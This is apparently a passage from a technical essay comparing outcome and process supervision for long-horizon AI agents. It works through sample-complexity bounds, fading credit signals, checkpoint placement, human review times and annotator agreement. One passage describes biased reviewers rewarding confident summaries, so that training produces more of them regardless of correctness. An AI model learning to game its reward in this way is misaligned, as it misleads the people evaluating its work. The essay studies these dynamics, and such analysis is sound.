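Ren and Xie cite H³/ε² for step labels, and Chen and colleagues proved H³/ε² for outcome labels, but ε is on a different scale in each. An attempt can earn up to H in the first and at most 1 in the second, so on a 100-step task an ε of 1 means losing 1% of the maximum reward in the first and all of it in the second.

To compare them, let δ be the loss as a fraction of the maximum return. If the maximum is H, then ε = δH, so H⁴/ε² becomes H²/δ² and H³/ε² becomes H/δ². If the maximum is 1, then δ = ε.

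| Result | Maximum return | As published | For a loss of fraction δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Xie, outcome labels, stored data | H | H⁴/ε² | H²/δ² |
| Lower bound for step labels, stored data | H | H³/ε² | H/δ² |
| Jia and colleagues, outcome labels, stored data | 1 | H³/ε² | H³/δ² |
| Chen and colleagues, outcome labels, new attempts | 1 | H³/ε² | H³/δ² |

The table leaves out coverage and other factors that don't directly involve H. The results cover different sets of problems, so the comparison isn't exact. If each step can earn at most 1 and the maximum total is H, no step can account for more than 1/H of that maximum. If the total is capped at 1 instead, a single step can account for the task's whole value, as when an agent spends a day preparing a contract and then either sends it to the right person or doesn't.

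The right scale depends on how much loss the developer can accept. If the developer can accept losing 5% of the value of any task, the last column applies, and going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of outcome-labelled trajectories needed by 100 and the number of step-labelled ones by 10. If the developer can accept at most one step's worth of loss, however long the task, ε must stay fixed, and the same change in length multiplies those numbers by 10,000 and 1,000 respectively.

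### From labels to hours

None of these papers estimates human time, but their rates allow a rough calculation. It assumes that actual growth follows the worst-case rates of Ren and Xie and that the fractional loss δ stays fixed. The starting figures are invented: at 10 steps, the shop needs 100 labelled trajectories, whether it judges them whole or step by step, and a verdict on a whole trajectory takes ten minutes, while a step label takes one.

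| | 10 steps | 100 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with outcome labels | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| Trajectories with step labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| Outcome labels in total | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| Step labels in total | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100-fold |
| Hours for outcome labels, if a verdict always takes ten minutes | 17 | 1,667 | 100-fold |
| Hours for outcome labels, if the reviewer reads every step | 17 | 16,667 | 1,000-fold |
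| Hours for step labels | 17 | 1,667 | 100-fold |

With step labels, the number of trajectories needs to grow only a tenth as much, but each trajectory has ten times as many steps to label, so the total number of labels rises 100-fold with either method. The difference in human time comes entirely from how long each label takes. If a verdict takes as long for 100 steps as for ten, human time grows at the same rate for both methods. If the reviewer has to read everything to reach a verdict, the time needed for outcome supervision grows from about two working days to more than eight working years, while step labels take about ten months.

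Some verdicts take roughly the same time however long the task is. Once the payment system has run for a month, checking whether the accounts balance takes about as long for a system built in 2,000 steps as for one built in 200. Judging whether the code will be easy to maintain requires reading it, which takes longer when there is more code. Many verdicts probably fall in between. If the time per verdict grows with the square root of the number of steps, the hours spent on outcome labels rise about 316-fold.

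Step labels can also take longer on longer tasks, as in the online shop's code reviews. If the time per step label doubled between 10 and 100 steps, the total would rise 200-fold instead of 100-fold. In this calculation, process supervision saves time only if judging a whole trajectory slows down more than judging a step does. But the calculation understates the benefit of step labels for problems like the two-action one, because 100 trajectories would still be enough at 100 steps and the hours would rise only tenfold.

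### Where the assumptions fail for language-model agents

The theorems require the true reward to be among the candidates the learner considers. In Ren and Xie's basic result, the value of an attempt must also be a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Software often violates this. For example, an early decision to round prices to whole cents may do no harm until a later step adds currency conversion. The theory can accommodate such cases by including the whole history in the state, so that the penalty falls on the later step. But the learner then has many more reward models to choose from, and the number of trajectories it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The bounds for stored data and for new attempts that use value estimates also require completeness, meaning that the learner's estimates of future value are flexible enough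 for every reward it considers. Nobody can check these conditions directly for a large neural network.

Coverage is a more serious problem. A language model chooses each token from all the text so far, so its state contains its whole history. Jia and colleagues point out that step-level coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory-level coverage. Different histories never lead to the same state, so there are no routes to recombine, and the argument that rules out hidden errors no longer helps. This can be less of a problem for a robot, which may reach the same position by many paths. Two coding agents can also arrive at identical code, but each one's next step still depends on its own record of how it got there. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies a setting in which the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the horizon, and notes that the polynomial equivalence of outcome and process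 supervision doesn't apply there.

Trajectory-level coverage can still be good if the agent already succeeds fairly often. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a new policy that reproduces only its successful attempts makes each of them 1/p times as likely as before. The trajectory-level ratio is then 2 at a success rate of 50% and 100 at a success rate of 1%, however many tokens the attempts contain. So developers who start with a capable model and choose tasks that it sometimes completes may avoid the exponential ratio, but they would not avoid it on a two-week project that the agent almost never finishes.

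The labels also have to be right on average. Least squares averages out random mistakes, as in the refund example, but not systematic ones. Suppose reviewers give two extra points to any attempt that ends with a confident summary, whether or not the work is correct. The learner will then credit a confident summary with two points, and training will produce more of them. More detailed labels could introduce new systematic errors because, as Efroni and colleagues warned, people's opinions may change when they have to give too many ratings.

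## When do judgments of the final result stop being enough?

The polynomial bounds assume that a task's value is the sum of its steps' values, as with a batch of refunds. But an agent that moves 100 tables of customer data into the new payment system and corrupts three has probably failed. When one wrong step ruins the result, or when later steps obscure the effects of earlier ones, the number of judgments of the final result needed for learning can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Some two-step tasks are also exponentially hard, for a different reason.

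### Tasks that succeed only if every step does

Ren and Xie also studied tasks in which an attempt scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. They proved that learning such a task from stored attempts can take on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even if the labels contain no mistakes and the step-level coverage ratio is only 2.

One example is the hidden-sequence problem with two options at each of H steps, which works like a combination lock. In the stored attempts, the agent chose each action at random. With 20 steps there are about a million possible sequences, so nearly every stored attempt fails, and each failure rules out only the sequence that the agent tried. At any given step, about half of the attempts took the right action, but the labels don't show which action that is.

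The proof compares two candidate sequences. The labels can distinguish them only if a stored attempt matches one of the two exactly, because every other attempt fails whichever candidate is right. With n attempts, the probability of a match is at most n × 2/2ᴴ. A policy that favors the wrong sequence takes a wrong action at some step at least half the time, so it succeeds at most half the time, while the best policy always succeeds. Ren and Xie conclude that in the worst case the expected loss is at least

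¼(1 − n × 2^(1−H))

This stays at 1/8 or more unless n exceeds 2^(H−2), which is 256 trajectories for 10 steps, about 262,000 for 20 and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 100. With step labels, a single attempt would be enough, because each step has only two options and marking one right or wrong also shows whether the other is right.

Ren and Xie use a coefficient κ to measure how much information about individual steps is lost when only the outcome is judged. It compares how much two possible reward rules disagree about individual steps with how much they disagree about the outcomes in the data. For example, two rules for the lock might disagree about a single step. If the outcome is a sum, they give different totals for every attempt, and κ is 1. If every step has to be right, they give different outcomes for only two of the 2ᴴ sequences, so κ is at least 2^(H−1). The number of trajectories that Ren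 and Xie's algorithm needs grows in proportion to κ. Many outcome rules between these extremes could therefore still be learnable if κ and a related coefficient for planning grow only polynomially.

The lock doesn't contradict the polynomial bounds, because they assume that the value is a sum of step rewards and the lock's value is a product. A developer could turn the product into a sum by including the full history in the state and assigning the whole reward to the last step, but this would raise the coverage ratio from 2 to 2ᴴ.

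Real agents do much better than random choice. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a task of H steps with probability pᴴ. Small differences in p therefore have a large effect on long tasks. Over 100 steps, an agent succeeds about 37% of the time if p is 0.99, but only about 0.003% of the time if p is 0.9.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success on 100 steps | Success on 2,000 steps |
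|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 37% | 1 in 540 million |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | practically never |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task about once in three attempts, which is plenty to learn from. At 90%, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take a reviewer three working years.

Step labels recover the missing information, but adding them up can give failed attempts high scores. In *The Critical Horizon* (February 2026), Seyed Emadi notes that the 99% agent gets an average of 99 steps out of 100 right but still fails 63% of its tasks. Emadi also examined 50 language-model solutions to school mathematics problems. In eight of them, an automatic check approved at least 80% of the steps but the final answer was wrong. In six of those eight, it approved every step because it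 tested the arithmetic but not whether the model had set up the problem correctly.

Training directly on the probability that every step is right, which is the product of the steps' individual probabilities, can make the learning signal very weak. If each of 100 steps is right 95% of the time, the signal is only 0.6% (0.95⁹⁹) as strong as when training on the sum of those probabilities. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the agent improves.

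### How the effect of an early step fades

In many tasks, later steps can repair a mistake or spoil good work, so one mistake doesn't settle the outcome. Suppose the design of the payment system is either sound or flawed at some point. Each later step has a 4% chance of making a sound design flawed and the same chance of making a flawed design sound. The system passes its final test if the design is sound at the end.

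Each step then multiplies the difference between the two success rates by 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92. Detecting a difference of size x takes about 1/x² verdicts, so the number of verdicts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps left.

| Steps left | Success if sound now | Success if flawed now | Verdicts needed to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 28% | 5 |
| 50 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 4,200 |
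| 100 | 50.01% | 49.99% | 17 million |

Emadi proved a general version. Let Δ² be the strength of the signal right after step t, meaning how differently the work is likely to stand after a good step and after a bad one. Let η, a number between 0 and 1, be the largest share of that signal that can survive one further step. In the example η is 0.92², or about 0.85, because the signal depends on the square of the difference. By the end of the task, the signal is at most

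η^(H−t) Δ²

and telling a good step from a bad one takes at least about one divided by this number of verdicts. To find how far back n verdicts can reach, let k be the number of steps left and set n η^k Δ² equal to 1. Taking logarithms gives

k = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. The paper's example is a semiconductor production line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers (n) and a signal strength (Δ²) of 0.2, so ln(nΔ²) is ln(2,000), or 7.60. If η is 0.85, ln(1/η) is 0.163 and the horizon is about 47 steps, so final tests can't reliably judge the first few stages. If η is 0.90, ln(1/η) is 0.105 and the horizon is about 72 steps, which covers the whole line. Extra verdicts extend the horizon slowly. At η = 0.85, testing a million wafers instead of 10,000 would extend it from 47 steps to 75.

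Emadi tested the prediction on artificial chains with a known η. With η at 0.7 and 1,000 verdicts for each possibility, accuracy in judging a step fell from 89% one step before the end to chance around 23 steps before the end, close to the predicted 26. The decline was gradual, so the critical horizon is not a sharp boundary. These tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how quickly the signal fades in the work of real agents.

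This doesn't contradict the polynomial results, for two reasons besides the poor coverage in Emadi's setting. First, the theorem concerns tests that use only the final verdicts. A learner that can recognize a sound design in the records could work backwards, first finding which late states usually pass and then which earlier states lead to them. Second, the theorem concerns judging one particular step rather than finding a good policy. With 50 steps left, the flawed design lowers the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, so a developer who cares only about the final test loses little by missing it. The flaw would matter more if repairing it later took up half the project.

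### Why parallel attempts add little

Developers often run several attempts from the same starting point and average the results. This reduces noise, but less than it seems to if the results are correlated. If W attempts have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. As W grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6 independent ones, and 500 are worth 5.

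When Emadi had a language model solve school mathematics problems, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.49, so 16 attempts were worth 2.2 independent ones. At η = 0.85, using 16 attempts would extend the critical horizon by about five steps but require 16 times as many verdicts.

The correlation presumably reflects differences between problems, since a model tends to solve an easy problem every time and fail a hard one every time. Repeated attempts can therefore still accurately measure the chance of success on one problem, but they are a poor substitute for new problems for learning whether a kind of step is good in general. Making the model's choices more random would reduce the correlation, but Emadi points out that it would also blur the effects of early steps faster.

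### A task of two steps

Chen and colleagues constructed a task in which the cost of learning from final scores is exponential even though H is only 2. Suppose the shop's agent has to find the best of a huge number of pricing plans, each described by d numbers. Let x measure how similar a plan is to the best one, with x = 1 for the best plan itself. The two steps earn

first step: (1 + x + bonus) / 3

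second step: (1 − x) / 3

The closer a plan is to the best one, the higher its expected reward in the first step and the lower its expected reward in the second. The two effects cancel, leaving a total of (2 + bonus)/3. Only plans above a certain similarity to the best one get the bonus, and the candidates differ enough that only the best one gets it. All the other plans therefore have the same expected total, so the learner has to try them more or less one by one. The number of candidates in the proof grows as 1.5^(d/2), which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200.

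With step labels, the score for the second step alone shows how close a plan is to the best one. The learner then needs only on the order of d²/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best plan. Ignoring constants, that is about 4 million attempts for d = 200 and ε = 0.1.

This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' polynomial bound, which is proportional to coverability. Each plan leads to its own state, so no way of collecting data can cover them all well, and coverability is at least the number of plans. Liu and colleagues' bounds avoid this problem by assuming that each step's reward is a weighted sum of the d numbers. The total is then also a weighted sum, so each score provides information about other plans. The assumption about rewards fails here because the bonus is not a weighted sum of the d numbers.

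The example depends on exact cancellation. If the second step offset only 90% of the first step's gain, the total would still rise gently towards the best plan. The learner might need about 100 times as many attempts as with step labels, but not exponentially many. So the example shows that the total can hide the values of individual steps even in a short task, but it is weaker evidence that this happens often in real tasks.

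### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint reduces the number of steps over which a signal can fade. If a reviewer judges the work at step u, the effect of step t has to remain detectable for only u − t steps, instead of the H − t steps to the end of the task. With m checkpoints, the task has m + 1 stretches, and the hardest step to judge is at the start of the longest one. When every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing is best, because the longest stretch cannot be shorter than H/(m + 1).

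Emadi compared placements of three checkpoints in a simulated 20-step task with η = 0.9. The worst-case error was 0.41 when the checkpoints came after steps 5, 10 and 15, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when they were near the start, near the end or in random places.

If some steps blur the signal more than others, the best rule is to put each checkpoint as late as the number of verdicts allows. In Emadi's example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the early contacts blur the signal much more than the later ones. With 1,000 customers, one checkpoint, after contact 16, is enough.

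Checkpoints add to the cost of each attempt but can greatly reduce the number of attempts. In the semiconductor example, a final test costs $10 per wafer and each intermediate inspection $50. At η = 0.85, the formula gives these approximate minimums:

| Checkpoints per wafer | Longest stretch | Wafers needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 stages | 16,905 | $169,000 |
| 1 | 25 stages | 291 | $17,000 |
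| 4 | 10 stages | 26 | $5,000 |
| 49 | 1 stage | 6 | $15,000 |

A single checkpoint makes each wafer six times as expensive to test but cuts the total cost by about 90%. Inspecting every stage costs more than inspecting at four points.

Longer tasks need more checkpoints, because no stretch between checkpoints can be longer than the critical horizon, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the number of attempts grows as a fixed power of the task length H, the stretches can lengthen only in proportion to log H, so the number of checkpoints must grow at least in proportion to H/log H. For example, with H² attempts, η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, a task of 100 steps needs at least 2 checkpoints, one of 1,000 steps at least 13, and one of 10,000 steps at least 96.

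Checkpoints replace exponential growth with nearly linear growth in the judgments per attempt, but the total can still be very large. Each attempt at the 2,000-step payment system would need at least 42 checkpoints. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,000 attempts would take at least 35 working years.

Reviewers' mistakes shorten the stretches further. If reviewers only judge whether the work is sound or flawed, 80% accuracy reduces the 47-step critical horizon to about 40 steps, and 60% accuracy to about 27. Some unfinished work can't be judged at all. Emadi mentions proof steps that look wrong until later steps explain them, and components that nobody can test before assembly.

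Checkpoints also help when every step of a task has to be right. If a reviewer gave a separate verdict on each block of ten steps in a 100-step lock, opening it would take a few thousand random attempts instead of about 10³⁰. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. In its simulated task, a model needs more than 12 million attempts to succeed once, and training on final results alone fails completely. The paper's method rewards the model for reaching intermediate points that contain everything the rest of the solution depends on. This makes the learning signal exponentially stronger relative to the noise, but someone has to provide the points, using information the model doesn't have.

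### Do capable agents avoid the worst case?

The exponential results describe worst cases, and developers usually start with a pretrained model that already has some chance of success. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives the best evidence that final results can be enough in practice. It describes an open model with 14 billion parameters that trained only on final results, using just 90 tasks, and reached the top of the leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The paper attributes earlier failures of this kind of training to two practical problems: too few attempts with differing results, and policies that drifted too far from their starting point. The same approach also improved software repair.

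Theory supports this explanation but also shows its limits. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that training on final results takes a polynomial number of verdicts on problems the base model already has a reasonable chance of answering correctly. If the model does little better than random guessing, improvement may take exponentially many verdicts.

In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first learned from the correct derivation reached about 85% accuracy when trained on final results. With the same training, the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it almost never produced the complete chain of reasoning.

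A model that is likely to succeed on short tasks won't necessarily be likely to succeed on long ones. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), if a model is competent on blocks of B steps, its chance of completing a task of T steps can be exponentially small in T/B. For example, if the blocks were independent, a model that completes 90% of ten-step blocks would complete about 35% of 100-step tasks but only about 0.003% of 1,000-step tasks.

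If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each eight-hour stretch of work, and the stretches are independent, it would complete 0.1% of 80-hour tasks. Benchmark results suggest a slower decline. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the agent would complete 9% of 80-hour tasks. Agents may do better than the independent calculation because they notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

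But an average success rate can hide tasks on which the agent practically never succeeds. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on a task called BoxNet. The model succeeded in 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them. Its chance of solving one of the unsolved problems in a single attempt was probably far below 3.8%, so judgments of the final result would have taught it almost nothing on those problems.

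After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the two BoxNet figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. On mathematics problems, the trained models usually succeeded more often on single attempts but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. So training on final results can extend what a model can do, but it often just makes existing abilities more reliable.

### What developers would have to measure

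To tell whether final verdicts are enough for a particular agent, developers would need its success rate on each task at full length, not an average over tasks or an extrapolation from shorter ones. They would also need to know whether a single mistake ruins the result, which they could test by having reviewers score finished work with known numbers of mistakes. The polynomial bounds are a reasonable guide if the score falls steadily with each mistake, but the task is more like the lock if the first mistake reduces the score to zero.

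To measure how quickly signals fade, developers could insert a known mistake at one step, let the agent continue, and compare its success rate with that of unaltered runs. Repeating this at different distances from the end would show how much of the effect survives from each distance. Emadi suggests sampling many continuations from different points in the work and measuring how much they overlap, which doesn't require inserting mistakes. More overlap means the signal fades faster. Developers would also need to measure the correlation between attempts to know how much repetition helps.

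These measurements are practical when a program judges the attempts. If a person needs 16 hours to judge each attempt, judging 1,000 would take one person eight working years. If all 1,000 failed, the developers would know only that the success rate was probably below 0.3%.

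## How long does it take to judge a long piece of work, and do judges agree?

The 16-hour figure for judging the shop's payment system is invented. Measured times range from about ten minutes for a short agent run to tens of hours for an attempt to reproduce a research paper. Reviewers usually agree on whether an attempt succeeded, but often disagree about which step caused a failure.

### Measured review times

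Short agent trajectories take minutes to judge. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), who could see an AI model's assessment, took 8–12 minutes to check an industrial agent's trajectory for invented information. In *Counsel* (2026), people checking errors that AI judges had flagged averaged about 20 minutes per trajectory on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and 30 minutes on DA-Code, where agents write code to analyze data.

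In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks, on runs of up to 100 steps. The work took about 800 hours and produced final verdicts on 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes per verdict. Three people judged each of 1,128 runs, and these 3,384 judgments took at most about 14 minutes each on average. The 800 hours also include the time senior reviewers spent on 282 disputed runs and on rechecking hard cases. Most of the 47 minutes therefore came from repeating the judgment, and a little came from the 109 runs that the team discarded.

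Professional work takes longer to review. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's version of it, or 27% as long. The experts estimated the first figure themselves, while monitoring software recorded the second. When judging, they saw only the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, not the steps that led to it.

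Review on this scale removes much of the benefit of a fast model. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But suppose an expert reviews each result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse than a human's. Ignoring the model's own few minutes, the average time is

109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

where w is the share of results that the expert accepts. GPT-5's share was 39%, which gives 355 minutes, only 12% less than doing the task without AI. If the share is below 27%, reviewing the model's work costs more time than it saves. Newer models do better, but even a model whose work was always acceptable would save at most 73% of the expert's time if the expert kept reviewing everything.

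Research takes even longer to judge. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, which would take an expert at least several days per paper. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so reviewing an attempt could take about as long as doing the work. The graders used checklists with an average of 416 pass/fail criteria per paper, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, grading one attempt would take 104 hours.

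Review time rises from the shortest of these tasks to the longest, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much detail the reviewers had to provide. The GDPval experts compared finished products, while the PaperBench graders judged hundreds of separate points.

### How the question changes the time

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) timed two ways of labelling videos of robots at work, using 12 annotators and 100 trajectories. Giving numerical scores for progress took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. Marking where each subtask ended and where the robot performed badly or lost progress took 1.5 minutes. The faster method was also more reliable, with reviewers accepting 90% of its annotations without changes, compared with 76% of the numerical ones. At these rates, labelling a five-minute assembly task would take 7.5 minutes instead of 13.

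*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two labelling methods with five annotators. In an eight-hour shift, they labelled 250 samples (1.9 minutes each) when they only had to say whether the robot was making progress, standing still or going backwards, and 100 samples (4.8 minutes each) when they had to mark the boundaries between subtasks. In the Grana study, however, marking only the subtask boundaries was the fastest method, at 1.1 minutes per minute of video. Which method is fastest probably depends on the task and the labelling software.

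The simpler question reduced labelling time by a factor of 1.7 in one study and 2.5 in the other. Even with these savings, a video that is twice as long takes about twice as long to label if annotators still have to watch all of it.

### Reviewing 30,000 lines of code

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that programmers at one organization wrote about 106 lines of code an hour. Their colleagues reviewed a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects, so a colleague's review took about half as long as writing the code. When programmers checked their own code, they read over 700 lines an hour and found only 14% of the defects. Some of the difference in defects found may be due to who read the code rather than how fast they read it.

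Suppose an agent rewrites the whole online shop in a day and produces 30,000 lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer needs 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and misses 32% of the defects. Adding a second reviewer who independently misses the same share reduces the missed defects to about 10% but doubles the review time to 300 hours. At 700 lines an hour, one reviewer finishes in 43 hours but misses 86% of the defects.

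In a survey reported in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of research software engineers spent no more than five hours a week reviewing code. At five hours a week, one careful review of the agent's day of work would take 30 weeks.

Reading faster doesn't solve the problem. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites measurements by Russell (1991), from which the last column follows by multiplication:

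| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Reviewers who read code five times as fast found about the same number of errors per hour. If this holds generally, the time needed to find a given share of the errors grows in proportion to the amount of code. But in another set of inspections, by Basili and Perricone, the number of errors found per hour rose from 0.8 to 1.8 as the reading speed increased from 50 to 150 lines an hour, then fell to 1.2 at 200.

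### When only the length changes

Code review also comes closest to testing the effect of length with the type of task held fixed, because reviewers do the same job on changes of very different sizes. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the number of defects reviewers found per line dropped sharply when they had more than 200 lines to review. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two more studies in which reviewers were less effective on larger changes. Google advises its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large.

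One likely reason is that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change, as found in earlier research described in *Does Order Matter?* (2026). If so, a longer review takes more time and also makes each judgment less reliable.

But these comparisons are not controlled experiments. Large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects per line, so reviewers might find fewer per line even if they stayed equally alert. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* mentions a report that inspectors found 72% more errors when the code was in smaller pieces, but notes that experimenters had not varied the size systematically.

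Agent trajectories have a similar problem. Sun and colleagues found that failed runs were much longer than successful ones, so comparing long runs with short ones partly means comparing failures with successes.

### Agreement on whether an attempt succeeded

Reviewers agree fairly well on pass/fail verdicts. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on 88% of verdicts about agents that operate phones. In OSReward, pairs agreed on 83%, and all three reviewers agreed on 75% of the trajectories. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tested agents on long tasks across several computer applications, agreement ranged from 89% to 99%, depending on the agent.

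High agreement can be misleading when nearly every attempt fails, because two reviewers who always wrote "fail" would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. One agent in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* had 97.7% agreement but a κ of 0.88, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. Across the three agents, κ ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

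Agreement is lower when reviewers have to judge quality. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time on which of two finished products was better. When other experts looked again at tasks where GPT-5 had lost to a human, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version. Some of this disagreement reflects taste rather than error, because the experts also considered style and formatting.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. When senior reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for OSReward's set of hard cases, they corrected 18 verdicts.

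### Agreement on where an attempt went wrong

Credit assignment is harder because the judge must identify which step caused the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed trajectories, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites. Annotators had to find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. That step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of trajectories more than 100 steps followed it.

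A 223-step run that planned a trip on a $1,200 budget shows the difficulty. At step 73, an agent began recording nightly room prices as two-night totals, so the room it chose appeared to cost $317 instead of $634. With flights at $596, the trip cost at least $1,230, but a later check approved the budget, and another agent corrected a separate arithmetic mistake without noticing this one. A reviewer could plausibly blame step 73, where the mistake first appears, step 74, which records the chosen room, or the check that missed the mistake. Under the benchmark's rules, the answer is step 73.

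Zhang and colleagues had 310 pairs of annotations in which two people had independently examined the same trajectory:

| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6–20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Annotators often disagreed about who was responsible for the error as well as when it occurred. Pairs of annotators named the same agent or other participant 66% of the time. The median distance between their chosen steps was zero when they named the same participant and 42 steps when they didn't. In an earlier practice round on 100 trajectories, only 25% of pairs had chosen the same step, so training may have helped. Two experts later settled the disagreements, and the team excluded 60 of 1,200 trajectories because the labels were ambiguous or poorly supported.

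Each annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes, or about 13 seconds per step. At that pace, finding the decisive error in the payment system's 2,000 steps would take more than seven hours.

The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, and people who knew the systems well might agree more often. The students also used AI-written summaries to navigate the records. The summaries didn't identify the step at fault, but they may have raised agreement by leading different annotators to focus on the same places.

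The benchmark doesn't show that length caused the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary length while keeping the tasks the same. They compared how well AI methods found the decisive step in shorter and longer trajectories. Every method did best on the shortest group, but accuracy didn't fall steadily as trajectories got longer or as the error got further from the end. The best method matched the final human label for the decisive step in 24% of trajectories.

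*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with κ between 0.78 and 0.94 for labels on 1,184 failed coding runs. Those runs were shorter, averaging 42 steps. An AI model had also drafted the labels, and both annotators reviewed the draft before deciding. Two people who start from the same draft are likely to agree more often, whether or not the draft is right.

*ATBench* (2026) gives clearer evidence that agreement depends on the question, because the same three people answered different questions about the same 50 unsafe trajectories. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels 80–88% of the time when they were asked about the source of the risk and the resulting harm, but only 60–72% of the time when they were asked how the agent had failed.

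### What unreliable labels cost

Less reliable reviewers have to provide more labels to teach the same amount. Suppose a reviewer gives the right pass/fail verdict with probability q, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. An agent with a true success rate of s then gets a "pass" with probability

qs + (1 − q)(1 − s) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)s

If the true success rates of two agents differ by x, their recorded rates differ by only (2q − 1)x. As in the two-action problem, detecting a difference of size x between rates near 50% takes about 1/x² labels. The reviewer's mistakes therefore multiply the number of labels needed by

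1 / (2q − 1)²

| Reviewer's accuracy | Labels needed, compared with a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 6.3 times |
| 60% | 25 times |

If judges' accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, 16 times as many labels are needed. If each judgment also takes two hours instead of ten minutes, the total review time rises 192-fold. The extra labels can come from new attempts, so nobody has to judge the same attempts again.

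Reviewers' mistakes matter more when the agent rarely succeeds. If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, about 11% of attempts are marked as passes, and only one in twelve of those passes is correct. Estimating the agent's success rate then takes about 15 times as many labels as it would with a perfect reviewer, compared with 1.6 times as many when the agent succeeds about half the time.

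Agreement between reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many extra labels are needed to make up for their mistakes. If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rates, the multiplier is 1/κ, where κ is their agreement corrected for chance. The pass/fail verdicts on phone and computer agents would then need about 1.1 to 1.5 times as many labels as error-free verdicts. The GDPval comparisons would need about 2.4 times as many, if chance agreement is 50% and all the disagreement is error. The true multiplier is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree even when they are wrong.

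If LongRCA Bench annotators who miss the right step rarely choose the same wrong one, their 40.3% agreement implies that each is right about 63% of the time, since 0.63² is about 0.40. Asking more people until two agreed would then take about three annotations on average, or nearly two hours per trajectory. This estimate assumes that all trajectories are equally hard. In practice, annotators would agree quickly on easy ones and might never agree on some others.

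### Verdicts that stay cheap

Some work can be judged with almost no human time, however long it took. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) contains 46 long tasks that agents carry out on a command line. When an agent finishes, a program inspects the files, outputs and test results left behind and scores each of several subgoals.

People still have to write the tests, but only once per task. If writing tests for the payment system takes 20 hours and developers use them on 1,000 training attempts, each attempt takes 72 seconds of human time. If the shop needs only one payment system, the full 20 hours go into checking that one system. Automatic tests therefore save much more time in training than in supervising a one-off project.

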